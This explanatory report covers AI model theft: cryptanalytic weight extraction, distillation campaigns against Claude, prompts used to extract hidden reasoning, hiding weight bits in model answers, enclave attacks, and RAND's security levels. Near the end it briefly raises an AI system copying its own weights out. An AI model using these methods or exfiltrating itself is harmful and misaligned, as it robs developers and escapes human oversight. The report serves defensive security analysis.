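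The obvious defence is to reveal less. If the toy detector rounds its probabilities to two decimals, the attacker calculates weights of 1.95 and −0.98, which still make a good copy. If it returns only "yes" for a positive score and "no" otherwise, he can hold the second feature at zero and search for the value of the first at which the answer flips. Starting from the range −1 to 1 and halving it twenty times, he finds −0.25 to within two millionths. The same search on the second feature gives 0.5. From these two points he can work out that the weights are 4 and −2 times the constant, and one known answer gives him the constant's sign. He never learns its size, but the yes-or-no answers don't depend on that. Hiding the probabilities raises the number of queries he needs from three to about forty.

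Tramèr and colleagues got similar results with larger models. Label-only attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries, but the copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs.

### Networks with hidden layers

To copy a ReLU network from its explanations, an attacker looks for jumps in the slopes of its output, which occur when a neuron switches on or off. Without explanations, the attacker can measure the slopes by querying the network. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov began this line of work in 2020, using methods from codebreaking.

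If the slopes for two inputs jump by 2 and −1, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 may have switched on, but a neuron with weights −2 and 1 switching off would cause the same jump. The attacker therefore has to recover each neuron's sign separately. After recovering the first layer, the attacker can calculate its outputs and use them to attack the second, and so on through the network. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) traces how researchers made this practical. A method whose running time grows only polynomially with network size appeared in 2024 for attackers who see the raw scores, and a full extraction of trained networks followed in 2026.

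Attackers who see only labels have a harder task. They can trace the boundary between two classes, which bends wherever it meets a neuron's switching point. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gave the first such attack and reported that copying a network with 100,000 parameters took several hours on one processor core. But its method for finding the signs takes exponential time, so this result is a poor guide to how long deeper networks would take. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) replaced that step with a walk along the boundary. However, its tests of the walk on trained networks used a program that could read the network's internal state, which a real attacker cannot do.

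*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) also disputes the claim that the attack runs in polynomial time. A single neuron that is almost always on can block the attack, because the attacker has to find an input that turns it off. The paper shows that this becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper.

Their 2026 paper nevertheless reports the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep networks of this kind. The new method finds each neuron's sign from about 50 boundary points that the attacker has already collected, whereas the walk needed 100 to 1,000 points and further queries from each. The networks classify handwritten digits or small pictures of clothing and have four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. If they read all 784 pixels, each has about 14,000 weights. The copies gave the same label as the originals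 on over 98% of 100,000 test inputs, which were random noise rather than pictures.

The attacker in these experiments knows the network's layout, can submit any numbers as input and gets answers computed at high precision. Two further papers from September 2026, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, drop the assumption that the attacker knows the layout. The second paper does so for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. A language model has billions of weights, a different design and inputs made of words, and nobody has come close to recovering a whole one this way.

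### The last layer of a language model

The final step of a language model is linear, however. The model multiplies a short internal vector by a large matrix to produce a score for every word in its vocabulary. The vector is much shorter than the list of scores, so the scores cannot vary independently. Carlini and colleagues (2024) exploited this constraint in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*.

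A toy model knows five words and has an internal vector of two numbers:

| Word | Row of the matrix | Scores for vector (3, 1) | Scores for vector (1, 2) | Scores for vector (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| allow | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| block | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| scan | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| wait | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| report | (1, 2) | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The attacker sees only the three columns of scores, each from a different prompt. The third is the first minus the second, and every column from a further prompt is also a combination of the first two. The number of independent columns, or rank, is therefore two, which is the length of the hidden vector. With a real model, the attacker collects a few thousand answers and looks for the point after which new ones add only rounding error.

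The columns also reveal the matrix, though not completely. Doubling every number in the matrix and halving every internal vector would leave the scores unchanged, as would any other reversible mixing of the vector's two numbers if the matrix were adjusted to undo it. The attacker can't tell which of these versions the model uses, and he learns nothing about the earlier layers, which do nearly all of the model's computation.

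Companies did not show customers the full list of scores, so the team had to rebuild it from many partial answers. For under $20, it recovered the final matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that their vectors were 1,024 and 2,048 numbers long. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it recovered the vector's length and estimated that recovering the matrix would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. One remedy the paper proposes is to stop customers from adjusting the scores of chosen words and viewing the resulting probabilities in the same request. This would not affect most users, but some developers had a legitimate use for the combination.

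### Training an imitation

A thief who wants the model's abilities doesn't need its weights. Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student reads the teacher's text and adjusts its own weights to make each next token more probable:

loss = −Σ log p(next token in the teacher's text)

If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.61 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.8, the token adds only 0.22. A one-word answer gives the student one token to learn from, but the reasoning that led to it may contain hundreds. So distillers particularly want a model's reasoning, which companies now mostly hide.

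AI companies commonly and legitimately use this method to make cheaper versions of their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using it on Claude without permission. It reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a February 12 letter to a US House committee, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Google's threat analysts also documented attempts to extract Gemini's abilities, according to Just Security.

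In June, Anthropic told US senators that the Qwen laboratory of the Chinese technology group Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). By September, Anthropic was accusing seven laboratories in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table gives Anthropic's minimum counts; most of the later ones are taken from EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

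| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

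The totals are hard to compare because they cover such different periods. DeepSeek's figure comes to about 860,000 exchanges a day and Moonshot's to 250,000.

Some of this traffic came from people who did not know they were talking to Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports an allegation that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 accounts, and presented the replies as its own model's. Anthropic says such sessions contained names, email addresses and company data.

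### How strong the allegations are

Only Anthropic can see its own logs, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome. It also uses the campaigns to argue for restricting chip exports to China. But its evidence is more specific than a count of suspicious accounts. Anthropic says in its February report that it matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Industry partners confirmed some of the findings.

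The totals for each laboratory are less certain. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the laboratories buy access from the same resellers. Not every exchange became training data, since Alibaba allegedly also used Claude for ordinary engineering work. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much the copying improved their models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not quantify them.

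On September 8, 2026, the US government took the companies' side in a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. It names six firms, including StepFun, and claims that distillation is the core of their development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. The advisory is careless in places. For example, it lists GPT-5 among the sources of the data that DeepSeek gathered for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out.

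China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound", EconoTimes reports. The government also threatened countermeasures if Washington used the allegations to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The accused companies have said little. Alibaba had not answered a June request for comment, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of research at SenseTime, who points out that the whole industry distils models. Anthropic named SenseTime too three months later. Western critics add that the American companies trained on other people's books and articles without permission. This is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't show whether the campaigns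 happened.

### Limits and bans

Companies usually limit how much each account can use their models. Anthropic says Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. With a daily limit of 100 exchanges per account, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts to match that peak. That is not far beyond what resellers already manage, since one network that Anthropic found in February controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once.

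Detecting coordinated accounts is more promising, because they share features that honest customers' accounts don't. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and had synchronised timing. The three agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. But when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. Resellers mix distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, and questions forwarded from real users look like ordinary use. Laboratories also buy saved conversations between other people and American models, and bans can't prevent this because the laboratories need no account to read them.

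### Hiding the reasoning

Withholding a language model's reasoning resembles withholding a classifier's probabilities, and attackers got around it too. Anthropic describes prompts that made Claude write its reasoning into the visible answer, or "translate" its earlier reasoning. One laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Claude's defences rejected the great majority, and the laboratory then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

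In October Anthropic announced stronger measures. It now restricts the movement of reasoning data between accounts, apparently to stop a trick mentioned in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), in which Moonshot replayed material from one session in another. A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and persistent abusers face usage caps and must pay for blocked requests. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that distillers now collect 90 to 99% less data.

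That is the best result anyone has reported for a defence of this kind, but the company measured it itself, within weeks, and can count only the distillers it recognises. It would therefore count a distiller who has learned to pass as an ordinary customer as a success for the defence. Distillers may also still get enough exchanges to benefit. The same cut would have left between 1.5 and 15 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, and Anthropic's own research found that distillation brings significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Attackers can also switch targets. Zhipu reportedly gave up on Fable, Anthropic's more advanced model, because its defences were harder to get past, and turned to Opus 4.6.

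### Marking the answers and spoiling them

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the teacher leaves in its text. The company might use a secret key to divide all words into two halves, "green" and "red", and have the model slightly favour green ones. A student trained on this text may pick up the preference. Unmarked text of 10,000 words should contain about 5,000 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 50. If a rival's model produces 5,200, that is four standard deviations above the expected number. If words were independent, which they aren't quite, an excess at least this large would happen by chance in about one in 30,000 tests.

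A watermark can provide evidence only after the theft, and a distiller can weaken or remove it by first having another model reword the answers. OpenAI says in its letter that Chinese developers already clean their data on a large scale. Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using network addresses and account records, not marks in the text.

Fingerprints are secret questions that the owner has trained the model to answer in an unusual way, much like a harmless backdoor. They work better for detecting stolen weights than for detecting distillation, because a model trained on the original's answers learns the unusual answer only if the person copying it happened to ask the secret question. A thief who has the weights can try to remove the fingerprint by training the model further.

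The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, to make them worse training data. The main objection is that the laboratories run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, according to the same advisory. A distiller who notices the change can discard the spoiled answers or switch accounts. If the company suspects the wrong customer, that customer gets a worse answer without warning. A hospital, for example, would be better off with a refusal, because its staff can see a refusal and ask someone else.

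### What honest customers pay

The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* repeats Anthropic's claim that its new classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests. A business that sends 50,000 requests a month could lose up to 50. Some developers had to rewrite their software to fit the new rules. Since September 24 the company has also charged for certain blocked requests, so customers may pay for requests that were blocked by mistake. New customers in education, security research and start-ups face stricter identity checks, because fraudsters used those routes most. Users also lose the ability to read how the model reached its answer, because its reasoning is now hidden.

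Anthropic bears part of the cost of defending against distillation. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. Besides protecting its sales, Anthropic has a safety reason to accept this loss, because a student model doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguard classifiers and may not learn its refusals. The Tribune also cites an assessment by CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre, that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is the most capable open-weight model yet for cyberattacks. Anthropic claims that Zhipu built those abilities partly by distilling American models. If so, anyone can now download a model with abilities partly copied from American ones and use it without the monitoring and account bans that protect the originals.

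## Protecting the weight files from intruders

An intruder who copies a model's weight file gets the original without paying to train it, whereas distillation requires millions of the model's answers and produces only an imitation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens.

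Most later work on weight protection uses this document's vocabulary. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It lists the ways to steal weights, grades the attackers and describes the security needed against each grade.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

The document lists 38 routes, or attack vectors, in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing someone's credentials, breaking the system that checks credentials, and bypassing it, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, including theft through queries. The other four cover intercepting signals or reaching isolated networks, getting into the building, tampering with suppliers, and recruiting or threatening employees.

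Recruiting an employee is easier than many people assume, because a spy doesn't have to say whom he works for. An engineer who thinks her company is too secretive might give files to someone posing as a campaigner for openness, even if she would never knowingly help a foreign government.

The experts scored each route from 1 to 5 for each of five grades of attacker. Each score is an estimate of how likely a single operation using that route is to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. Eight routes got the lowest score for the three weaker grades but a higher score for at least one of the two stronger grades, so a company that plans only for criminals may overlook them.

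The scores are rounded judgements. The experts mostly agreed about weaker attackers but disagreed about states. RAND warns that the scores may be too low, because most operations by the best-resourced states never become public.

Closing one route does little to protect the weights while others stay open. If an attacker can try five independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the overall chance of a breach is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Closing one route completely lowers it only to 34%.

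### Five security levels

Each of the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, corresponds to one grade of attacker and includes everything required at the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, a record of every copy, outside security reviews |
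| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that hinders copying, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, mathematically verified hardware, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

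SL2 leaves out insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 addresses them mainly by reducing the number of people with direct access to the weights. Researchers can still run the model through an approved interface that has no function for copying the file.

The number of independent security layers also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 30% chance of defeating each layer, the chance of defeating all of them would be 9% with two layers, 0.8% with four and 0.007% with eight. But layers that share an administrator or a supplier are not independent, and one bribe may defeat several at once.

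The experts agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but not on what the top levels require. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some experts insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others called cutting access that far unnecessary or unworkable.

### Can anyone reach SL5?

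In 2024, RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". It believed that standard products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies. Sella Nevo, the lead researcher, wrote in a later essay, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, that no existing facility could make full use of frontier AI models and also defend them against such states. He estimated that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars to build.

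RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic and concludes that developers could build SL5 data centres today with proven technologies, provided the centres only run finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them through data diodes, devices that let data flow in only one direction.

The two assessments are compatible because the 2026 design sacrifices much of a data centre's usefulness. It has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Training new models under SL5 protection is a harder problem. The design also still needs detailed engineering and prototyping.

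### A draft standard for training under SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is working on that problem. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on things a company must start years ahead, such as buildings and chips. The draft's main example of a company that would need SL5 is one close to automating its own AI research.

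The attacker they plan for is equivalent to 1,000 experts who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and are years ahead of published knowledge. Against him, they require:

- a network for training and internal use with no connection to the outside
- separate zones within it for machines that hold the weights, where only tested and digitally signed programs may run
- hardware that caps how much data can leave each zone
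- buildings modelled on the rooms where US intelligence agencies handle secrets, with shielding against stray radio signals and no wireless devices
- at least two vetted people present whenever anyone is inside
- two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, on every link between sites

The draft calls the zones "Weight Enclaves", but they are isolated networks inside a building, not enclaves in a processor.

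Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge several unsolved problems. They doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and laws in some states, such as California and Illinois, may restrict monitoring. They do not know whether any long-distance link can be made safe against a nation-state, even with two encryption devices. Under the draft, a company's own security chief certifies its buildings, and they ask whether this certification means much.

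Adversarial inputs are an unsolved problem for weight protection too. Training data has to enter the isolated network from outside, and an attacker may have poisoned it. The draft requires companies to hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it before it enters the network. But the group accepts that the best available screening is not enough against sophisticated attackers, and that reaching SL5 may require a research breakthrough in robustness.

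### Limiting what can leave

Because weight files are large, a company can protect them by limiting how much data gets out. A model with one trillion weights of one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes. If an intruder can send out 1 gigabyte a day unnoticed, the theft takes 1,000 days, during which the company may catch the intruder or replace the model. Compressing the weights fourfold would shorten the theft to 250 days.

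A thief may be able to compress the weights much further than is practical in a product, because he can accept slow decompression. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reported compression of 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality, which would shorten the theft to between 10 and 62 days. A company that bases its limit on the uncompressed file size may therefore be wrong by a factor of up to 100.

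The limit has to be in hardware, because an intruder who controls the computers can switch off a limit in software. Thiergart and colleagues treat the hardware limit as the last defence, which still works when monitoring has failed. They don't specify a figure, because it depends on the model's size and on how long a theft the company can tolerate.

The cap also restricts the company's own transfers. If two sites train one model together and exchange a one-byte update for each of a trillion weights, every exchange is 1 terabyte, which would take 1,000 days at 1 gigabyte a day. The draft therefore requires staff to carry large transfers between zones on encrypted drives. This may make training across several sites impossible, or force companies to change how they do it, for example by exchanging updates only once a day.

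A public chatbot sends out far more than 1 gigabyte. If it writes 10 billion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, its answers alone come to 40 gigabytes. The SL5 draft avoids this problem because it covers only internal use, and it suggests saving bandwidth by removing the model's reasoning or summarising results before they leave the zone. Experts in RAND's 2024 interviews argued heatedly over whether output limits are extremely useful with almost no side effects, or ineffective and very harmful to normal use.

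### Checking that answers are genuine

An intruder who controls the server that runs a model can hide pieces of the weights in its answers. Whenever two words would fit equally well, he could choose one to signal a 0 and the other to signal a 1. If the model produces 10 billion tokens a day, one bit per token adds up to 1.25 gigabytes a day. He could collect a full terabyte of weights in 800 days by asking ordinary-looking questions, and no cap on outgoing data would stop him if it let the answers through.

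In 2025, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues proposed a way to check whether an intruder is hiding data in a model's answers. A language model picks each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value, or seed. A second server that the intruder does not control can run the same question with the same seed and compare the results. If the first server has not been tampered with, the answers will match almost everywhere. Small rounding differences between machines can change a token when two candidates are almost tied, so the intruder can hide data only in those places.

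The researchers reported that, on a model with 30 billion weights, the check cut the amount of data an intruder could smuggle out by a factor of more than 200. The 800 days in the example would become 160,000. If the intruder first compressed the weights a hundredfold, the theft would still take 1,600 days, or more than four years. The check uses extra computing power, and it fails if the intruder also takes over the second server.

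### What an enclave encrypts

Companies routinely encrypt files on disks and in transit. But a processor has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, and whoever controls the machine's operating system can then read them from memory. Confidential computing closes this gap with enclaves, regions of a processor that keep data encrypted and hidden from the machine's own operator. On a server with graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of a language model's calculations, the weights pass through several states:

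| Where the weights are | State |
|---|---|
| On disk and on the network | Encrypted |
| In the server's main memory | Encrypted by the main processor |
| On the way to the GPU | Encrypted |
| Inside the GPU during calculation | Readable, but the hardware keeps the rest of the machine out |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two uses of this technology in running AI models. It can hide users' data from the service provider and the model from whoever operates the hardware.

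The owner of the weights must know that the enclave is real before sending them a key. Remote attestation provides the evidence:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone verify signatures made with it.
2. When the machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. Changing one character of the software would change the fingerprint.
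3. The owner's key server sends the chip a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs the number together with the fingerprint and sends them back.
5. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
6. If both are correct, the server releases the decryption key in a form that only this enclave can read.

The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report from a time when the machine was still sound.

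In 2024, the experts RAND consulted agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the next strategic step for protecting weights, though it was not yet ready for production. By 2026 the chips supported it, but not as fully as SL5 requires. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs rely on an enclave in the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so the GPU loses its protection if that enclave fails.

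Signatures do not prevent a malicious operator from running approved operations in an unapproved order. An operation that copies a block of numbers and one that sends results to the user may each be harmless, but together they could send out the weights. One remedy is for the GPU to check the order of operations as well as each operation. Another is to merge the operations into larger programs that someone has verified as a whole. It is uncertain whether either approach will work for everything researchers do with a model.

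### Enclaves broken with cheap hardware

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on enclaves: *WireTap*, *Battering RAM* and *TEE.fail*. In each, they placed a small device between a server's processor and its memory chips. The *Battering RAM* device cost about $50 to build, and the equipment for each of the other two attacks cost less than $1,000. Between them, the attacks defeated enclaves from Intel and AMD.

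The memory was encrypted, but the encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, so an observer can recognise repetitions and gradually work out secrets. *WireTap* and *TEE.fail* recovered the keys that processors use to sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker can make an ordinary computer pass for a protected one. *TEE.fail* showed that this also undermined Nvidia's confidential computing for GPUs, because it relies on the main processor.

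Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves are not designed to withstand attackers with physical access to the machine. Thiergart and colleagues found the same exclusion in the threat models for commercial AI chips generally. The reply is accurate, but many customers worry about such attackers. A company that rents servers may want an enclave because it doesn't trust the people who have physical access to them.

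Enclaves still help against network intruders, and a developer with guarded buildings can make physical access difficult. The forged reports are a wider problem because an attacker could extract a key from a server he had bought himself, and a key server that accepts any genuine chip would then accept his. The developer can reduce this risk by accepting only chips on a list of its own machines. It must then rely on physical security to protect those machines, which is why the SL5 draft combines tamper-resistant chips with mantraps and two-person rules.

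### What developers claim, and who has checked

In May 2025 Anthropic announced stricter security, which it calls ASL-3, with the release of Claude Opus 4. It described more than 100 controls, including approval by two people for access to the weights and preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth. Anthropic aimed the measures at criminals and other non-state attackers. It excluded states and sophisticated insiders, so it claims narrower protection than RAND's SL3, which covers insiders.

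Nevo compared the 2025 commitments of two other developers with RAND's levels. For models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, Google DeepMind planned SL2, which does not stop criminal syndicates or insiders. OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo attributes these weak commitments partly to competition, because a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. Either company's actual security may be stronger than its commitments.

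There is little outside evidence of how well AI companies protect their weights, and most of it is unfavourable. *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (Perrigo) describes an outside assessment which concluded that all the new US data centres for advanced AI were exposed. In the talk *Security*, a speaker said that AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which RAND's SL2 already forbids. Neither source is an audit of a particular company.

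Public standards are only now being written. In July 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, issued the first public draft of its threat and gap analysis, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but Thiergart and colleagues note that listed contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. Their contributions are even weaker evidence that either company has adopted the draft.

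### The leaks so far

RAND counted one leak, arguably two, of a model among the best of its time. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. In January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of an older model.

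Both companies had already shared the weights with outsiders, so it took only one careless or disloyal recipient, and no break-in, to leak them. Enclaves and bandwidth caps inside the developer's data centre would not have helped. Enclaves on the customer's machines might have, but only if the customer could run the model without holding a readable copy of the weights.

Companies also expose data by mistake. RAND cites a 2023 incident in which Microsoft's AI researchers made 38 terabytes of confidential data accessible. A single wrong setting can thus expose dozens of times as much data as the one-terabyte model in the example, with no daily limit to slow the theft.

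These cases provide little evidence about thefts by states, because a spy who steals weights has good reason to keep the theft secret and the owner may never notice it.

### Attackers who have AI to help them

RAND's 2024 grades are based on an attacker's resources, such as money, skill and staff. AI systems can now supply some of that skill. In April and May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported tests in which AI systems completed multi-step attacks on simulated networks, moving from one machine to the next without a person directing each step. The simulations had no active defenders, so the results are better evidence of the risk to poorly guarded networks than to well-guarded ones.

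The grades still describe what a defence has to withstand, but they are no longer a reliable guide to which attackers belong in each. A small criminal group with a capable model may be able to carry out operations that once needed a large team. Nevo expects AI to strengthen attackers with fewer resources in this way. He also expects attackers to benefit first, because they can use a new tool at once, while defenders have to test it, get approval and install it.

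RAND said that its feasibility scores applied only at the time of writing. The scores for weaker attackers and ordinary hacking are probably the most out of date, although the experts agreed on them most. AI makes less difference to attacks that require someone to enter a building, intercept a delivery or win an employee's confidence in person. States also still have the advantage of the agent networks and access they built over decades.

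Each score estimates the chance that a single operation succeeds, so the overall risk also depends on the number of attempts. If AI lowers the cost of an operation enough that an attacker can run 100 instead of one, a 1% chance per attempt becomes a 63% chance of at least one success. That figure would be lower if the attempts were similar, because whatever stopped the first would probably stop the rest.

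An AI system could also try to copy its own weights out of the building, and Thiergart and colleagues count such a system as a kind of insider. A bandwidth cap works against it as it does against a human intruder. But the first draft contains no measures specifically for this case, even though AI systems would write and run research programs every day on the network it describes.

### Secrets small enough to remember

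Even perfectly protecting the weights does not protect the knowledge of how to make them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND framework, covers the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new way to clean training data or to train a finished model further.

Such insights are valuable because they save computing power. According to figures the researchers cite, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, it halves three times in two years, so a rival who stole two years of progress could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power.

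A thief can use stolen weights immediately but gets only one model, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, given the chips, data and engineers to use it. A criminal gang would therefore usually prefer the weights, while a state with its own AI industry might prefer the method. Some insights lose their value within weeks because others discover them independently.

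Limits on outbound data don't protect a written description of a method, because the description is too small. A 2,000-word description takes up about 12 kilobytes, which a limit of 1 gigabyte a day lets through in about one second. An employee can also remember the idea. Experts at a RAND workshop said that some of the most important insights could leak in an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

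Thefts of this kind have already happened. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took details of its technology from staff discussions, but did not reach the systems that held its models. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems.

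Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights and define five levels of security against them, parallel to those for weights. Their central principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. One team might know how the company selects its training data and another how it schedules the training, but neither could read the other's documents. The lower levels mostly extend good corporate practice. The top two may require isolated buildings, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

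These restrictions slow research more than comparable protection for weights does, because researchers make progress by talking to one another and seldom need to copy a weight file. A company can therefore choose different levels for weights and insights. One example given in the research is SL4 for weights with only SL2 for insights. This would make sense for a company that expects attackers to want its finished model more than its methods.
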